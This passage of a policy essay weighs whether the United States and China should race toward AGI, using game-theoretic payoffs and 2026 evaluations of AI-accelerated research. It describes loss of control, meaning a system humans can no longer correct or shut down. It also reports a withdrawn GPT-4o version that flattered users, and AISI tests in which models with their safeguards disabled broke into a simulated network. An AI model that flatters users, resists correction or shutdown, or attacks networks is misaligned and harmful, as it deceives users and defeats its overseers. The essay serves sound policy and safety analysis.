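Whether the "arms race" label is accurate affects which evidence applies. The studies that linked arms races to war mostly measured growth in military spending, so their results are a poor guide to a competition in which one side's budget grows by 7 percent a year. But Glaser's test doesn't depend on the label. A program that costs less than 1 percent of the budget could make the United States less safe if it puts untested systems into service, and a 42 percent increase could be the best choice available if China would take advantage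 of restraint. Scharre rejects the label but still wants the United States to compete, while Ferguson accepts it and wants an arms control agreement with China.

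## Is racing the best policy for the United States or China?

Other writers have applied Glaser's question to AI, asking whether either country would do better to hold back. Most of them consider only a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, or artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A country could stay out of that race and still use AI in its factories and armed forces.

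In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner "complete dominance" over states without it. If he is right, a state that came second might never be able to catch up. A lead may also grow, because AI can do some of the research that improves AI. If the United States held back, China might continue, perhaps without Washington finding out in time. This case fits Glaser's conditions for rational racing fairly well, since it combines an offensive advantage with a technology that could make existing forces obsolete. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese planner could make the same case for racing the United States.

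### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind this case: that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

One danger of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the other side's data centers and chip plants before the project is finished. A rival that is racing understands what superintelligence could do, and it is unlikely to miss the project given the construction and electricity involved. It would have no reason to attack if it expected to win, but that would imply a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. If the rival can steal the research, the leader loses its advantage, and preventing theft makes an attack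 more attractive.

Another danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down the system. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since slow improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere. But fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people in a company or a security agency overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

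They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In this game, a state gets 10 if both hold back and 2 if it races alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would do best by racing alone, and each would race whatever it expected from the other. If p is the chance that state B races, state A expects 10(1 − p) from holding back and 2 − p from racing, so holding back is better when p is below 8/9. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

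The result depends on the numbers, which are illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 8/9 to 1/2. Another example in the same paper favors racing. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A state concerned with its survival would then build the system, despite a 10 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone.

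Calling the race "self-defeating" is therefore too strong. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that both countries would be better off if neither raced, but that was also true of the two states in Fearon's arming model, and neither of them made a mistake. Racing is suboptimal in Glaser's sense only if it is worse for a country than holding back when the other side may not. The decisive advantage that the winner is assumed to gain makes a race very dangerous, but it also makes it dangerous to be the only one who stops.

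### Would a lead be decisive?

Fearon rejects that assumption. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that every country would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even if AGI were built. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a better-equipped state, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

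The defender could also respond by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or hiding weapons on the seabed. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon concedes that AI could weaken some existing nuclear forces, and that restoring them might be costly and dangerous. An early lead might also help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear rival, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he does not expect AI to increase military power enough to justify panic about coming second.

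Evidence from 2026 makes a large technical lead more plausible. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a "naive extrapolation" would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

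Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas, which adds to the speed-up. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling research labor alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. If this is roughly right, a country short of chips would gain much less from AI researchers than a country with plenty.

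Faster research does not necessarily widen a lead, though. Suppose an American company is ahead by six months' progress at the old pace. If it doubles its speed for a year and a Chinese rival does not, the gap grows to eighteen months. If both double their speed, the gap remains six months' worth of progress, which the rival can now cover in three months. METR studied one American company, so its results can't show which is happening. The rival may also steal advances it can't make itself. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, cites RAND's finding that leading companies were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state hackers.

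METR's evidence doesn't contradict Fearon's argument. Research that runs twice as fast could produce a very large lead in AI, but that lead would not necessarily let the leader find every submarine. If Fearon is right about nuclear forces, a country can survive coming second, and the case for racing is much weaker. The Manhattan Trap's argument is then weaker too, because a rival has less reason to attack a project that can't disarm it. But governments' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might attack because it wrongly expects its rival's AI to be decisive.

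### Attack and defense

Computer security provides the clearest evidence that AI can help an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

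This is a striking advance in eight months, but the network had no active defenders, so AISI measured only the attacker's side of the offense-defense balance. A company could use the same model to find and fix the holes in its own network first. The advantage would then depend on how quickly defenders could make repairs, which may take a long time in old military and industrial systems.

Fearon suggests that cyberattacks could even make war less likely if both sides have the tools, because a general who can't be sure that the enemy has stayed out of his networks will have less confidence in any complicated plan, including a surprise attack. Fearon guesses that AI will favor the defense on land, because better sensors and more accurate fire are hardest on troops who have to cross open ground. The evidence for an offensive advantage is therefore strong in only one domain, and incomplete even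 there. It does not show that a state with a modest lead in AI could conquer another.

### Can either side see restraint and trust it?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can monitor a technology most easily when its military and civilian forms look different and when it has few links to the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Nuclear power plants meet the second condition, since a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI meets neither condition, and inspectors would need access to code, data and methods of use, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

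Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and superintelligence is not yet part of any economy because nobody has built it. They acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

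The METR findings bear on that condition, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Better methods are harder to detect by satellite than data centers are. Tadepalli's reply is more encouraging for arms control, because it implies that limiting the computing power used for research would slow progress. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary commercial use in the same buildings. Brundage suggests that countries could account for how they use most of their advanced chips, which would reduce the unexplained remainder he calls "dark compute." He also notes that past agreements with serious verification took years to negotiate and prepare.

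Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies instead of a treaty that limits AI itself. Members would audit one another and make military AI recognizable through separate hardware, digital watermarks or records of how a system reaches its decisions. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, much as American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

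This could make it easier to see what kind of forces a rival is building, which was one of Jervis's two variables, but it would not stop anyone from racing to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could work only if being first brought no massive advantage and cheating brought only small or brief gains. Their solution therefore depends on Fearon being broadly right. The incentive to cheat would be greatest if a lead were decisive, which is the case where Katzke and Futerman most want an agreement.

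### Accidents and lost control

Brundage argues that racing increases a danger both countries share. His evidence comes from companies and is more recent than Scharre's examples from military programs. Two years before he wrote, developers sometimes held a model back for many months before release, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks to test a model. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. This evidence shows that competition is shortening the time for tests, but it doesn't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

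Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. A faster race would shorten that period. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so prevent some of the misunderstandings that lead to war. But her argument also requires enough openness for governments and competing companies to follow one another's progress.

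A race makes that openness harder to get. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may lose out. She also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, there is less uncertainty for a race to remove. Brundage has the stronger case on present evidence, though a slow and secretive competition could still be as dangerous as Kreps says.

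The size of the shared risk is unknown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It added that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The low-risk finding is reassuring about those models but provides little evidence about superintelligence.

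### Companies and other domestic interests

AI companies are an obvious candidate for what Glaser calls an internal cause. Mueller points out that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because large promises attract investment. He adds that the US government has a relatively small voice in the discussion. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority." Such claims can distort policy by making falling behind seem more dangerous than it is. They may also alarm Beijing and make it more likely to race.

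A company's interest in racing doesn't prove that the policy is wrong. British shipbuilders profited from the naval race with Germany, and Britain may still have been right to build. To show an internal cause, one would have to show that the government had a better option and chose a worse one because of domestic pressure. Nobody has yet shown this for American or Chinese AI policy. Companies also don't always push toward more dangerous competition. Vaynman and Volpe expect some to accept common standards for commercial reasons.

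### The example with a shared risk

The earlier numerical example can include the danger that Brundage describes, though neither he nor Glaser uses this model. State A had a 0.90 chance of remaining secure if neither state raced, 0.85 if both did, and 0.60 if only B did. Now suppose that a race between two states adds a 0.10 risk of a disaster that would harm both, and that B racing alone adds 0.05 because B is under less pressure to hurry. A's chances fall to 0.75 if both race and 0.55 if only B does. With p as the chance that B races even if A holds back, A's chance from holding back is

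0.90(1 − p) + 0.55p = 0.90 − 0.35p

Holding back is better if this is greater than 0.75, so p must be below 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. Without the shared risk, the threshold was 1/6. A state that put p at 0.30 would therefore have been right to race without the shared risk, but does better to hold back once that risk is included.

The other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumptions | A's chance if both race | A's chance if only B races | Restraint is better if p is below |
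|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Shared risk of 0.10, or 0.05 if B races alone | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Twice that shared risk | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Shared risk of 0.10 or 0.05, and a nearly decisive lead | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Shared risk of 0.10 or 0.05, and a lead that matters little | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the last row, which is closest to Fearon's view, A should hold back unless it is certain that B will race, and even then it would lose nothing by holding back. The row above has the same shared risk, but A should race if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B will. Disagreement over whether a lead would be decisive can therefore affect A's choice more than a large disagreement about safety.

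The shared risk favors restraint only to the extent that A's restraint reduces it. If B racing alone were as likely to cause a disaster as both racing together, the threshold in the second row would drop from 0.43 to 0.375. Nobody has measured the size of the accident risk, the extra risk from a second racer, the harm from coming second or p for AI, so all four are matters of judgment.

### What each government can expect of the other

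The Chinese government must see a high probability, p, that the United States would race even if China held back, given the Trump administration's aim of AI dominance and its 2027 budget request. By Glaser's test, racing is therefore easier to defend for China than for the United States, unless China's nuclear forces would keep it safe even if it fell behind. This conclusion doesn't depend on a judgment about China's aims.

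The American estimate of p is more uncertain, because China's official defense budget contains little information about AI. Vaynman and Volpe think China is already racing, and cite the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mueller thinks China might instead choose to be a "fast follower," letting American companies reach AGI first and then trying to put it to better use. In that case, both countries would speed up if the United States sprinted and slow down if it held back. Washington can't tell from China's behavior so far which account is right, because China has never had to respond to American restraint.

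The United States and China can reach limited agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That promise requires little sacrifice from either side, so it is weak evidence that either would give up a lead in AI.

Glaser's advice on China addresses the disputes in which a country might use a lead gained by racing. *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025), an announcement from MIT, summarizes his argument that geography and nuclear weapons should keep the United States secure as China rises. He thinks the danger comes mainly from East Asia's territorial disputes, above all the one over Taiwan. He would end the American commitment to Taiwan, carefully calibrate US protection of disputed features in the South China Sea, and strengthen the alliances with Japan and South Korea. He would also drop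 nuclear and conventional weapons policies that needlessly provoke China.

If Glaser is right about American security, the United States is closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it. His policy could also lower p, since China would have less reason to race if it felt less threatened. Fearon's main example of how an AI lead could help China in battle was an attack on Taiwan, and the United States would have less to lose from such a lead if it no longer planned to fight there. But Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies depend on. Ending the commitment could therefore remove one reason to race while letting China threaten the American lead by cutting off those chips.
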